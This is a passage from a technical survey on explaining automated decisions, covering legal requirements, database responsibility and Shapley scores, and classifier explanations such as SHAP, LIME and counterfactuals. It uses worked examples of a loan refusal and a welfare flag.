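These entries are interpretations, since the articles name almost none of the properties. Fresz and colleagues read the GDPR as requiring identical explanations for identical cases, but not similar explanations for similar cases. Sovrano and colleagues read Article 86 of the AI Act as requiring similar explanations for similar cases. Lawyers may well disagree with both readings. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) studied legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* because so little was known about what they expect from explanations.

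The team then rated each method from 1 to 5 on every property. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. For each article, the calculation has two steps:

1. Divide each rating by 5, then take the weighted average within each of three groups: faithfulness, robustness (stability and resistance to manipulation) and complexity (brevity and detail).
2. Take the plain average of the groups that the article requires.

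A method fails if it gives the wrong kind of explanation, such as a general description of the model when the legal article calls for an explanation of one decision.

SHAP ranks first for Article 86, with an average score of 0.80 across three criteria. Its faithfulness ratings of 5 and 5 give 1.00, its robustness ratings of 4 and 4 give 0.80, and its brevity rating of 3 gives 0.60. The table shows the same calculation for some of the other methods.

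| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A score for each feature | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short if-then rule | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules selected with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | A simple local formula | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

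Anchors comes second because its brevity raises its average, even though stability is mandatory and its stability rating is 1, the lowest possible. Courts do not normally let an organisation offset the breach of one duty by exceeding another, so the calculation works better for choosing between methods than for testing compliance. A stricter rule could exclude any method with a rating of 1 on a mandatory property, but it would also exclude DiCE, whose counterfactuals resemble the form of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested under the GDPR.

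Sovrano and colleagues state that the scores do not prove compliance. ChatGPT first estimated the ratings, and the authors then checked them against the literature and revised them. The ratings are meaningful only in relation to the other methods in the set. Those for SHAP's faithfulness are based on exact calculation of its values, which common faster versions only approximate.

The team tested the ranking by changing the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the order stayed the same. This is mildly reassuring, but the team did not vary the ratings, which are less certain than the weights. If SHAP's two faithfulness ratings fell from 5 to 3, its overall score would drop to 0.67, just below Anchors. A critic could argue for a lower rating because SHAP can give a score to a feature that makes no difference to the decision.

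The calculation also doesn't account for whether the reader can use the explanation, and a ranking of A's three features falls short in this respect.

### Experiments with people

Only experiments can show whether a method with good ratings helps anyone, and several recent experiments measure what people prefer. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 41 people who returned for a second session each considered 34 credit rejections and chose between counterfactuals. The researchers had matched some of these to what each person had seemed readiest to change in the first session. Such matching is relevant to A, who may find a guarantor more easily than a better job. But people can clearly prefer one piece of advice to another without understanding the refusal or noticing an error in it. The same caution applies to *Informative Semi-Factuals for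 XAI*, which found that people preferred feedback with a reason added, like the second version of Cora's letter.

Other research measures whether people feel fairly treated. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which people were more likely to consider a decision fair if they received clear, individual reasons, whether a human or a machine had made it. This is a good argument for sending A a letter with such reasons, but weak evidence that the reasons are accurate, because a false but plausible reason might have the same effect.

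Some experiments put participants in the position of the decision-maker, so they are more relevant to human oversight than to applicants' rights. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) asked people to approve or reject eight loan requests, after eight practice requests. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and others saw the prediction explained by examples, rules, counterfactuals or Shapley scores. The AI was sometimes wrong, so the study can test whether an explanation helps the decision-maker catch a mistake.

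In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions without help, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus an indication of how biased those recommendations were. The explanations made the decisions fairer, but the researchers produced the bias figures with a random number generator. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a warning about bias, but not whether a real explanation method could give them an accurate one.

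Specialist readers struggle with explanations too. Górski cites earlier work in which lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP, because they were used to facts, evidence and arguments.

To test directly whether an explanation helps people use their right to contest a decision, researchers would give people refusals, some with a deliberate error in the data or the reasoning, and vary the accompanying explanation. They would then count how many people found the error and got the decision reversed. None of these experiments did that, so a bank can't learn from them which letter would best help an applicant challenge a mistake.

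## Scores that explain a database's answers

A database query can lead to a decision without any classifier, as with the flag on 12 Mill Lane. If the decision is automatic, the GDPR can also give the person it affects a right to know which data the controller used and how.

Suppose a city pays a supplement to households in which nobody works. Every month it runs a query that flags an address if someone registered there has a job. This month the query flags 3 Canal Street because of three tuples:

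| Tuple | Table | Content |
|---|---|---|
| r | Residents | Petra lives at 3 Canal Street |
| j1 | Jobs | Petra works at a bakery |
| j2 | Jobs | Petra works at a hotel |

Petra's parents, who receive the supplement, ask the city why it flagged them.

### Provenance

The usual starting point is provenance, the record of which tuples produced an answer and how they combined. For 3 Canal Street, the provenance is the formula "(r and j1) or (r and j2)", in which each bracket is one way of getting the flag. Researchers call such a formula the lineage of the answer. Software can produce it automatically, and *The Shapley Value in Database Management* mentions one example, ProvSQL, an add-on for the PostgreSQL database system.

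A lineage of three tuples is already close to an explanation, but lineages become unwieldy as they grow. In *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) imagine a user who asks a film database for the genres of all films directed by Burton. The user is thinking of Tim Burton and expects fantasy and horror, but the results also include Music and Musical. The lineage of those two answers contains 137 tuples, all connected to the answers but unranked, so the user doesn't know where to start. Someone who asked a public authority which data it had used, and got 137 records back, would have the same problem.

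### Causes and responsibility

To rank the tuples, Meliou and colleagues adapted Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation and the measure of responsibility that Hana Chockler and Halpern had built on it.

A tuple is a counterfactual cause of an answer if deleting that tuple alone removes the answer. The residence record r is a counterfactual cause of the flag, but the job record j1 is not, because j2 would keep the flag in place after j1 was deleted.

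A tuple is an actual cause if it becomes a counterfactual cause once certain other tuples are deleted. These tuples form its contingency set, and deleting them alone must not remove the answer. Deleting j2 leaves the flag in place, but then deleting j1 removes it. So j1 is an actual cause with contingency set {j2}, and likewise j2 is an actual cause with contingency set {j1}.

The responsibility of a cause t depends on k, the size of its smallest contingency set:

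responsibility(t) = 1 / (1 + k)

The responsibility is 1 for r, where k is 0, and 1/2 for each job record, where k is 1. It is 0 for a tuple that is not a cause.

In the film example, four tuples tie for first in the ranking for Musical with a score of 1/3: the film *Sweeney Todd* and the directors Tim, David and Humphrey Burton. The user can see that the query matched a surname that three directors share. *Manon Lescaut*, one of three films by Humphrey Burton in the lineage, comes last with 1/5. It makes a difference only after four other tuples are removed, namely the other two directors and Humphrey Burton's other two films. A city that matched residents to jobs by name could make a similar mistake and flag the wrong family, and a ranking might help someone notice.

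#### Choosing the possible causes

To calculate a score, one first has to decide which tuples may count as causes (endogenous tuples) and which to take as given (exogenous tuples). Meliou and colleagues leave this choice to the user, who can, for example, treat only the tuples in one suspicious table as possible causes.

The choice matters more when the organisation that made the decision also writes the explanation. Suppose the city assumes its register of residents is correct. Then r gets no score, and the two job records get 1/2 each. If Petra moved out last year, the city's letter would leave out the record her parents need to correct.

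#### Missing records

A missing record can also harm people, since a household might not get the supplement because a clerk never entered its application. In *Why so? or Why no?*, Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2009) proposed one framework for both answers and missing answers. For a missing answer, the possible causes are tuples that could have been in the database but are not, and the contingency set contains the other tuples that someone would have to add first. If only the application was missing, its responsibility is 1. If a required proof of address was also missing, each of the two records has a responsibility of 1/2.

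### The Shapley value of a tuple

*The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2019) treats a database's tuples as players and applies Shapley's rule for dividing their joint earnings, which are 1 if the answer to the query is yes and 0 if it is no. If the tuples arrive one at a time in random order, exactly one arrival turns the answer from no to yes, whatever the order.

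| Order of arrival | Tuple that creates the flag |
|---|---|
| r, j1, j2 | j1 |
| r, j2, j1 | j2 |
| j1, r, j2 | r |
| j1, j2, r | r |
| j2, r, j1 | r |
| j2, j1, r | r |

The residence record creates the flag in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Each job record does so in one order and gets 1/6. The values add up to 1.

The general formula groups the orders by which tuples have arrived before t:

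Shapley(t) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ q(S with t) − q(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of tuples that does not contain t. There are n tuples, |S| is the number in S, and q(S) is 1 if the tuples in S are enough for a flag and 0 otherwise. The second bracket is therefore 1 when adding t to S creates the flag, and 0 otherwise. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the n tuples in which exactly the tuples in S come before t.

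For j1, only S = {r} counts, and it contributes 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6. For r, the sets {j1} and {j2} contribute 1/6 each, and {j1, j2} contributes 2! × 0! / 3! = 1/3, which again adds up to 2/3.

### The causal effect score

Babak Salimi and colleagues proposed another score, the causal effect, in 2016. Bertossi explains that it treats each tuple as being in the database with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The causal effect of a tuple t is the probability of the answer when t is definitely present minus the probability when t is definitely absent.

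- With r present, the query flags the address unless both job records are missing, so the probability is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. Without r there is no flag. The causal effect of r is 3/4.
- With j1 present, the flag depends only on r, so the probability is 1/2. Without j1, the flag needs both r and j2, which has probability 1/4. The causal effect of j1 is 1/4, and the same holds for j2.

Livshits and colleagues proved that using 1/2 makes this score equal to the Banzhaf index, an established measure of voting power. The index gives every set of other tuples the same weight, whereas the Shapley value weights each set by the probability that exactly those tuples come before the one being scored in a random order.

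### What the household learns from each number

| Tuple | Responsibility | Shapley value | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| r (residence) | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| j1 (bakery) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| j2 (hotel) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

Responsibility is the easiest score for Petra's parents to use, because dividing 1 by it gives the number of corrections needed to remove the flag. If the residence record is wrong, correcting it is enough. If a job record is wrong, they need to get two records corrected, so the other one has to be wrong too. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

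The Shapley value shows the parents that the residence record accounts for two thirds of the flag, four times as much as either job. This fairly summarizes how the query combined the records, but the parents can't tell from it how many corrections they need. The causal effect is even harder to explain in a letter. It means that Petra's residence record would raise the chance of a flag by 75 percentage points if every record were as likely to be missing as present. No real record is missing half the time, so the figure describes the query rather than the family's situation.

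The scores don't show which record is wrong. Petra may well live at 3 Canal Street and have lost both jobs. If so, the highest-scoring record is correct and the other two are out of date.

All three scores rank the residence record first here, but responsibility often produces ties where the others do not. In Bertossi's example, a database stores links between places, and a query checks whether there is a route from a to b. There are three separate routes, with one, two and three links.

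| Link | Responsibility | Shapley value | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direct link | 1/3 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Each link of the two-link route | 1/3 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Each link of the three-link route | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Bertossi finds the tie counterintuitive because the direct link connects a to b on its own. But the tie makes sense for someone who wants to get rid of the answer, because that requires deleting one link on each route, and any link on a route will do. Responsibility suits a family that wants a flag removed, while the other two scores suit an analyst who wants to know which data contributed most to a result.

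### Database repairs

Responsibility is closely connected to an older problem in data management, that of repairing a database. Databases have integrity constraints, rules the data should satisfy, such as "nobody has two dates of birth". When the data break a rule, a repair is a version of the database that satisfies it and differs as little as possible from the original.

To find the causes of the flag, we can treat it as a violation of the rule "nobody registered at 3 Canal Street has a job". Two repairs restore consistency without deleting any tuple unnecessarily. One deletes only r, and the other deletes j1 and j2. Every tuple that some repair deletes is an actual cause, and the other tuples deleted with it are its contingency set. So r, which is deleted alone, has responsibility 1, and j1 and j2, which are deleted together, have responsibility 1/2 each. The repair with the fewest deletions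 shows which cause has the highest responsibility. Researchers can therefore use repair software and results about repairs to study causes.

A repair can also blank out a single value instead of deleting a whole tuple, so individual values can have scores too. If the city links its two tables by an ID number, the number in Petra's residence record would get a score of 1, and the matching number in each job record would get 1/2. These scores would be a useful hint if the city had given Petra somebody else's ID number.

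Shapley values can also measure how much each record contributes to breaking a database's rules. If we measure the violations by counting the pairs of records that contradict each other, a record's Shapley value is half the number of records it contradicts. A city could use these values to decide which records to check first.

#### When the rules must hold throughout

The calculations so far allow any deletion, including some that break the database's rules. Bertossi therefore describes a stricter definition of a cause, which requires the database to satisfy its rules after we delete the contingency set and again after we also delete the tuple.

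The example is a university database with the same pattern as Canal Street. One tuple lists John under the computing department, and two more list courses that he teaches there. A query returns people who are listed under a department and teach a course in it. For the answer "John", the three tuples have responsibilities of 1, 1/2 and 1/2. If a rule requires everyone listed under a department to teach at least one course there, deleting both courses would break it, so only the department tuple is still a cause. For a different query that returns everyone who teaches a course, the two course tuples are still causes under the rule, but their responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because the department tuple must also be deleted.

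A rule in the other direction reverses the ranking. Suppose the city's jobs table may list only people who are also in the residents table, a common kind of rule. Deleting Petra's residence record alone then breaks the rule, because her two jobs remain in the jobs table. If we delete the jobs first, the flag disappears before we delete the residence record. The residence record is therefore no longer a cause, while the job records keep their 1/2. Yet if Petra has moved out, her residence record is still the one that needs correcting. The strict definition keeps hypothetical databases realistic, but a city that used it without thinking could send the parents to the wrong record.

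### Which scores a computer can calculate efficiently

Complexity results in this field usually describe how the amount of computation grows with the size of the database for a fixed query. Most concern conjunctive queries, like the one behind the Canal Street flag, which look for tuples that meet several conditions joined by "and".

#### Responsibility

Meliou and colleagues show that the actual causes of an answer to a conjunctive query are easy to find with another database query. Calculating responsibility can be much harder because it requires finding the smallest contingency set. For conjunctive queries that use no table twice, they found that the problem is either solvable in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate, or NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on large databases.

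Responsibility is easy to calculate for the Canal Street query. The algorithm treats the tuples as pipes in a network and finds the smallest number of pipes to cut so that nothing flows from one end to the other. Queries whose conditions form a circle can be hard. Suppose an auditor looks for an official who approved a grant to a charity that rents its office from the official's landlord. Calculating responsibility is NP-hard if the grants, office leases and home leases are all possible causes, but it becomes easy if the auditor takes one of these tables as given.

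Later research has extended these results. *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (2015) also studies resilience, the smallest number of deletions that removes an answer, and similarly separates easy queries from hard ones. *New Results for the Complexity of Resilience for Binary Conjunctive Queries* (2019) finds further hard cases among queries that use the same table more than once. Such queries are common in practice. For example, the query that flagged 12 Mill Lane for having more than one adult has to compare two rows from the table of adults.

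Anyone who needs only the strongest causes can avoid a full search. Bertossi reports that checking whether a tuple's responsibility exceeds a given level is manageable as long as that level is not too low. A high responsibility means a small contingency set, so the search can stop early.

#### The Shapley value

Livshits and colleagues found an equally sharp division for the Shapley value, again for conjunctive queries that use no table twice. The value is easy to calculate if the query is hierarchical. A query is hierarchical if, for every pair of unknowns in it, no condition mentions both, or one of them appears in every condition that mentions the other.

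The Canal Street query has two unknowns, the person and the employer. The person appears in both conditions (residence and job) and the employer only in the job condition. The person's list of conditions contains the employer's, so the query is hierarchical, as is every query with at most two conditions.

Suppose the city counts a job only if the employer is on a register of active firms. The person still appears in the residence and job conditions, but the employer appears in the job and firm conditions. The two lists of conditions overlap, but neither contains the other. The extra condition makes calculating Shapley values #P-hard, roughly as difficult as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, so it can be impractical on large databases. Responsibility is still easy to calculate, because the three tables form a line and the network method still works.

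This would rarely be a problem for a single family. If only 12 tuples are relevant to a flag, a computer can try all 4,096 combinations. The difficulty arises when thousands of tuples contribute to one answer, and even then an approximation is often enough. A program can add the tuples in random order, check whether the answer appears when the tuple in question is added, and repeat. By the standard statistical bound for this method, about 740 repetitions bring the estimate within 0.05 of the true value with 95% probability, however large the database is.

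#### Totals and averages

Many official decisions depend on a number, such as a household's total wages. Each record's Shapley value is then in euros, which makes it easier to understand. Suppose Petra earns 1,200 euros at the bakery and 300 at the hotel. Each wage counts towards the household's total only if both the job record and the residence record are present, so the Shapley value splits the wage equally between them. The bakery record gets 600 euros, the hotel record 150 and the residence record 750, which adds up to 1,500.

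For sums and counts, the queries for which the Shapley value is easy to compute are again the hierarchical ones. Standke and Kimelfeld (2025), in *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries*, identify a smaller class of queries for which it is easy to compute with maximums, minimums and counts of distinct values, and an even smaller class for averages and quantiles such as the median. Their results apply when the number attached to each answer comes from a single table, as a wage would.

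### Scores from minimal supports

Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, object to the usual Shapley value for yes-or-no answers because it is hard to interpret and to calculate. The values always add up to 1, so any new relevant tuple changes the other tuples' shares. If the city added a third job for Petra to the database, the bakery record's value would fall from 1/6 to 1/12, even though the bakery job had not changed.

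Their alternative starts from minimal supports. A minimal support is a set of tuples that is enough to produce the answer and contains nothing superfluous. Canal Street has two, {r, j1} and {r, j2}. In the simplest version of the score, a tuple gets 1 divided by the size of the support for each minimal support that contains it:

score(t) = Σ 1 / |S|, over all minimal supports S that contain t

The residence record scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and each job record scores 1/2. These scores equal the responsibilities here, but the two measures would differ if there were a third job. The bakery record would still score 1/2, while its responsibility would fall to 1/3. The residence record's score would rise to 3/2. A score with no upper limit is awkward in a letter, because a family can't tell whether 3/2 is a lot.

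The new scores can be calculated efficiently for every fixed conjunctive query, and for unions, which join several such queries with "or". The calculation can still become very large if the query is long and complicated. The scores also work for the Mill Lane query. Any two of the three registered adults, together with the discount row, form a minimal support, so the discount row gets 1 and each adult's row gets 2/3.

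The new score is also a Shapley value, but for a game that assigns each set of tuples the number of minimal supports it contains, instead of 1 or 0. The conditions that single out the Shapley value apply only after a game has been chosen, so they can't be used to choose between the two scores. *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2025) extends this approach to databases with background knowledge, such as a rule that everyone on a payroll has a job.

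#### Explaining what is absent

Official rules have many exceptions, and an exception means that the absence of a record can affect the answer. Suppose the city does not flag an address if the working resident has an exemption, for example as an apprentice. Petra has no exemption on file. *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation* (Bienvenu and Figueira, 2026) offers two ways to score such a case.

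One approach treats the missing exemption as a contributor. Each minimal support then has three members: the residence record, one job record and the absence of an exemption. The residence record and the missing exemption each score 2/3, and each job record scores 1/3. If Petra is in fact an apprentice, the missing exemption is the most useful item on the list, because her parents can ask the city to add it.

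The other way scores only the records in the database. The residence record gets 1 and the job records 1/2 each, as before. Bienvenu and Figueira include this version partly because the number of absent records can be enormous and partly because it may seem odd to hold a nonexistent record responsible. Both versions give a score of zero to records that play no part in the answer, unlike an earlier Shapley score for queries with exceptions. In their example, a query checks whether any recipe contains fish but no meat, and the earlier score gives credit to the fish in a stew that also contains meat. But if the city scored only existing records, Petra's parents would not learn from the scores that an exemption could have prevented the flag.

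## Scores and counterfactuals that explain a classifier's decision

We can test whether a database record matters by deleting it and running the query again. We can't delete Applicant A's income in the same way, because the bank's classifier needs a value for every feature. Explanation methods instead either average over other applicants' values or replace A's value with a different one. Both approaches are easy to follow on the three-feature rule, under which the bank approves a loan if the applicant has sufficient income and either a clean payment history or a guarantor; A has none of the three.

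### SHAP and LIME

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which gives each feature an importance value for one prediction. SHAP applies the Shapley value with the applicant's feature values as the players.

The Shapley value needs a game, meaning a rule for what each set of players earns. In SHAP, a set S of A's feature values earns the average decision among people who share those values with A, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0:

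v(S) = average decision over everyone in the reference population who matches A on the features in S

This is the approval rate for the whole population if S is empty, and A's own result if S contains every feature. In Bertossi's example of John, the plumber from Harlem who earns 70K, one step in calculating the score for his income compares all applicants from Harlem with those who earn 70K.

Suppose each of the three features is favourable half the time, independently of the others, so all eight kinds of applicant are equally common.

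| Features fixed at A's values | Kinds of applicant left | Approved | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |
| History | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Guarantor | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| History and guarantor | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, alone or with others | 4, 2 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

Now we fix A's values one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much the approval rate changes at each step.

| Order | Income | History | Guarantor |
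|---|---|---|---|
| Income, history, guarantor | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, guarantor, history | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| History, income, guarantor | −2/8 | −1/8 | 0 |
| History, guarantor, income | 0 | −1/8 | −2/8 |
| Guarantor, income, history | −2/8 | 0 | −1/8 |
| Guarantor, history, income | 0 | −2/8 | −1/8 |
| **Average (SHAP score)** | **−5/24** | **−2/24** | **−2/24** |

The scores add up to −9/24, or −3/8, which is the fall from the average approval rate to A's result of 0. In percentages, the average applicant has a 37.5% chance of approval. A's income takes away 20.8 percentage points, and the other two features take away 8.3 each. (Bertossi counts a refusal as 1, which makes the same scores positive.)

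If A gets a better job and applies again, the bank still refuses, but the scores change. Income now scores +5/24 because it counts in A's favour, while history and guarantor score −7/24 each. A's payment history hasn't changed, yet its score is three and a half times as large. A value's SHAP score therefore depends on the applicant's other values, so A can't treat the first set of scores as a list of penalties to remove one by one.

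*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that imitates the classifier near one case. LIME makes altered copies of the applicant's data, records the classifier's decision on each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results. A large weight marks an important feature. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in this procedure, one of which is the choice of copies. If the copies cover all eight kinds of applicant equally, the best-fitting weights are 3/4 for income and 1/4 for each of the other features. If they cover only A and the three applicants who differ from A in one feature, every decision is a refusal and all the weights are 0.

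### Responsibility for feature values

Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020) adapted the responsibility score from databases to classifiers in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* and called the result Resp. For yes-or-no features, the formula is still 1/(1 + k), but k is now the smallest number of other feature values we have to change first, rather than tuples we have to delete.

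- **Income:** Changing it alone achieves nothing. If we first give A a clean history, the bank still refuses, but then changing income wins approval. So k is 1 and the score is 1/2.
- **History:** We first give A a sufficient income, which isn't enough, and then a clean history, which is. The score is 1/2.
- **Guarantor:** The same steps work with a guarantor in place of the clean history, so the score is 1/2.

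The scores tie because Resp depends only on the size of the smallest set, even though nobody gets a loan without a sufficient income. Income can be paired with either history or guarantor, while each of those can be paired only with income, but this extra option doesn't raise income's score.

This simple version has a problem with features that take many values. Bertossi's plumber would get the loan if he were 25, so his age has a responsibility of 1. But suppose 25 is the only age that would help. It then seems wrong to call age the main reason for the refusal. The general version of Resp therefore replaces the 1 on top of the fraction with an average:

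Resp = (1 − average refusal rate over all values of the feature) / (1 + k)

We calculate the average after making the k other changes, and if there are several smallest sets of changes, we use the one that gives the highest score. If John's age could be anything from 18 to 67 with equal probability, the score for age would be 1 − 49/50, or 0.02. Changing his income helps only if he also moves to Brooklyn. If half of all incomes would then be high enough, the score for income is (1 − 1/2)/2, or 1/4. Income now ranks far above age, whereas the simple version put age first. For A, the general version halves all three scores to 1/4, so they remain tied.

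Bertossi and colleagues tested Resp on credit risk data for which they also had an explanation taken from inside an interpretable model. Resp came very close to that explanation without using the model's internals. They attribute the remaining differences to the model's own explanation, which considers the applicant but not the rest of the population. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset. A second dataset had no such benchmark, so they could only compare Resp with SHAP and measure how much each depended on the way they grouped numbers into ranges. Most banks that need a black-box method would also lack a benchmark.

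### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take, and that loses this guarantee if any value is removed. A's refusal has two sufficient reasons. The first is the insufficient income, and the second is the poor payment history together with the missing guarantor.

Giving an applicant only one of several sufficient reasons for a decision can be misleading. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender that approves anyone over 20 who is borrowing for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. A 30-year-old student who meets all three conditions has three sufficient reasons. If the lender mentions only age and purpose, the student can't tell that the credit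 score would have been enough by itself, or even that it mattered. Listing every reason avoids this, but a large classifier can have far too many to read.

Biradar and colleagues therefore combine the reasons into a score for each feature. One of their methods, the Deegan-Packel index, works like the score from minimal supports for database tuples. For each reason that contains a feature, it adds 1 divided by the reason's size to that feature's score. A's income scores 1 from a reason of size one, and history and guarantor score 1/2 each from a reason of size two. Dividing by the number of reasons, two, gives shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

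The Holler-Packel index counts the reasons that contain each feature. Each of A's features is in exactly one, so they all get 1 and are no longer ranked. A third method takes 1 divided by the size of the smallest reason that contains the feature, which gives 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Biradar and colleagues call this the Responsibility index, but it depends on how few facts are enough to guarantee the refusal, whereas Resp depends on how few changes are enough to reverse it. Income ranks first under their index and ties with the other two features under Resp, so a bank that reported "responsibility" without saying which one it meant could be reporting either result.

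Sufficient reasons have an advantage over LIME because they describe the classifier itself rather than an approximation of it. But someone has to verify that no combination of the other features could change the decision. That takes four checks when there are two other yes-or-no features, but with hundreds of features, a program normally has to use the classifier's internal structure. An applicant or outside researcher therefore could not find the reasons just by submitting altered applications.

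### Counterfactual explanations

No single change would have got A the loan, because A had to break both sufficient reasons. That required changing the income and at least one of the other two values, so the two useful counterfactuals are changing income and history, and changing income and guarantor.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed an automated decision about them. In their example, a lender tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time, and argued that none of this requires explaining the classifier's internal logic.

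Their method searches for an altered application x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the classifier's output for the altered one, and y′ is the output the applicant wanted. The first part penalises distance from that output, and the second penalises distance from the real application. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. Repeating the search from different random starting points can produce several counterfactuals, which Wachter and colleagues think will often help more than the single closest one.

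The result depends heavily on the choice of distance d. They recommend dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies in the data, and summing these values. This puts pounds and years on a common scale and tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features.

They show why this matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. The network predicted a below-average result for one student with a previous grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. With an ordinary squared distance, the student would have needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, and an exam score of 20.6. With the recommended distance, the student could have kept the same grade average but would have needed an exam score of 34.9. The ordinary distance gave a useless answer because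 it counted a change of one grade point the same as a change of one exam point.

The simplest measure of a counterfactual's distance from A is the number of features it changes. The two useful counterfactuals each change two features, so they tie. The bank could break the tie by treating one feature as harder to change than another.

Either counterfactual would follow the Court of Justice's suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet case if a "variation" in the data can cover two items at once. The £45,000 counterfactual fits particularly well because it includes an amount.

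### Features are not actions

The strongest criticism of counterfactuals is that people who try to follow them can't change a feature directly. They have to do something in the world, and that may change several features at once, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*.

In one example, a lender considers income and length of employment. A refused applicant learns that earning $5,000 more would have been enough, and finds a better-paid job. The new job resets the length of employment to zero, so the lender refuses again. If the applicant had stayed and waited for a raise, both income and length of employment would have increased, and a raise of less than $5,000 might have been enough. The counterfactual was accurate, but it assumed that everything else would stay the same, and an applicant who didn't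 know that length of employment counted had no reason to stay in the old job.

The same change can also be harder for some people than for others. A may be able to ask an aunt to act as guarantor, while another applicant with the same three values has no relatives. A distance calculated from the bank's data can't reflect this difference. Barocas and colleagues add that two lenders with different data might give the same person different advice for reasons unrelated to that person, because one treats an extra year in a job as equivalent to $5,000 of income and the other to $10,000.

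There are usually many counterfactuals, so the lender chooses which ones the applicant sees. It also chooses which outcome counts as success. For example, a lender could explain how to qualify for a loan at a high interest rate, which earns it more, without mentioning that a different change would have secured a lower rate. To tailor the advice to the applicant's interests, the lender would need to know about their family, health and plans, and most people would not want a lender to collect that information.

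Giving people more counterfactuals reduces the lender's power over them but reveals more of the classifier. For example, if A receives both of the two-change counterfactuals and can assume that a better value never hurts an application, A can work out the bank's entire rule.

Counterfactuals can also go out of date, because lenders regularly retrain their models. Advice that is correct today may be wrong by the time A has found a better job. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. That would make counterfactuals much more useful to applicants, but a lender might have to approve people whom its newer model classifies as bad risks.

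### Feasible and causal recourse

Researchers have tried to meet some of these objections by restricting the changes a program may suggest. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) gives a typical current definition. A counterfactual is feasible if it keeps fixed features the same, changes one-way features such as age only in the permitted direction, and respects known causal relationships. It counts as recourse if it also stays close to the person's current situation and changes few features.

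The first two conditions are easy to apply. A can't undo a missed payment, so the bank could treat payment history as fixed, at least for the next few years. That would leave only one of A's two counterfactuals, the one with a sufficient income and a guarantor.

Causal relationships are harder to account for. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) argues that programs should search for the actions that take the least effort and then calculate all their consequences, because the nearest counterfactual describes only an end state. In the paper's example, a lender adds an applicant's salary to five times the bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

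Suppose, however, that people who want to buy a home save 30% of their salary, so that the balance equals 0.3 times the salary plus a personal amount. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Work out the personal amount from the applicant's present figures: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Choose an action, such as raising the salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate the balance: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

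The new total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so a $10,000 raise is enough, compared with $25,000 in the ordinary counterfactual. Ignoring causes can also produce advice that fails. Karimi and colleagues give the example of farmers who move a rice paddy uphill to increase the yield and find that the lower temperature cancels the benefit. They prove that acting on only the features a counterfactual changes is generally guaranteed to work only if those features don't affect any others.

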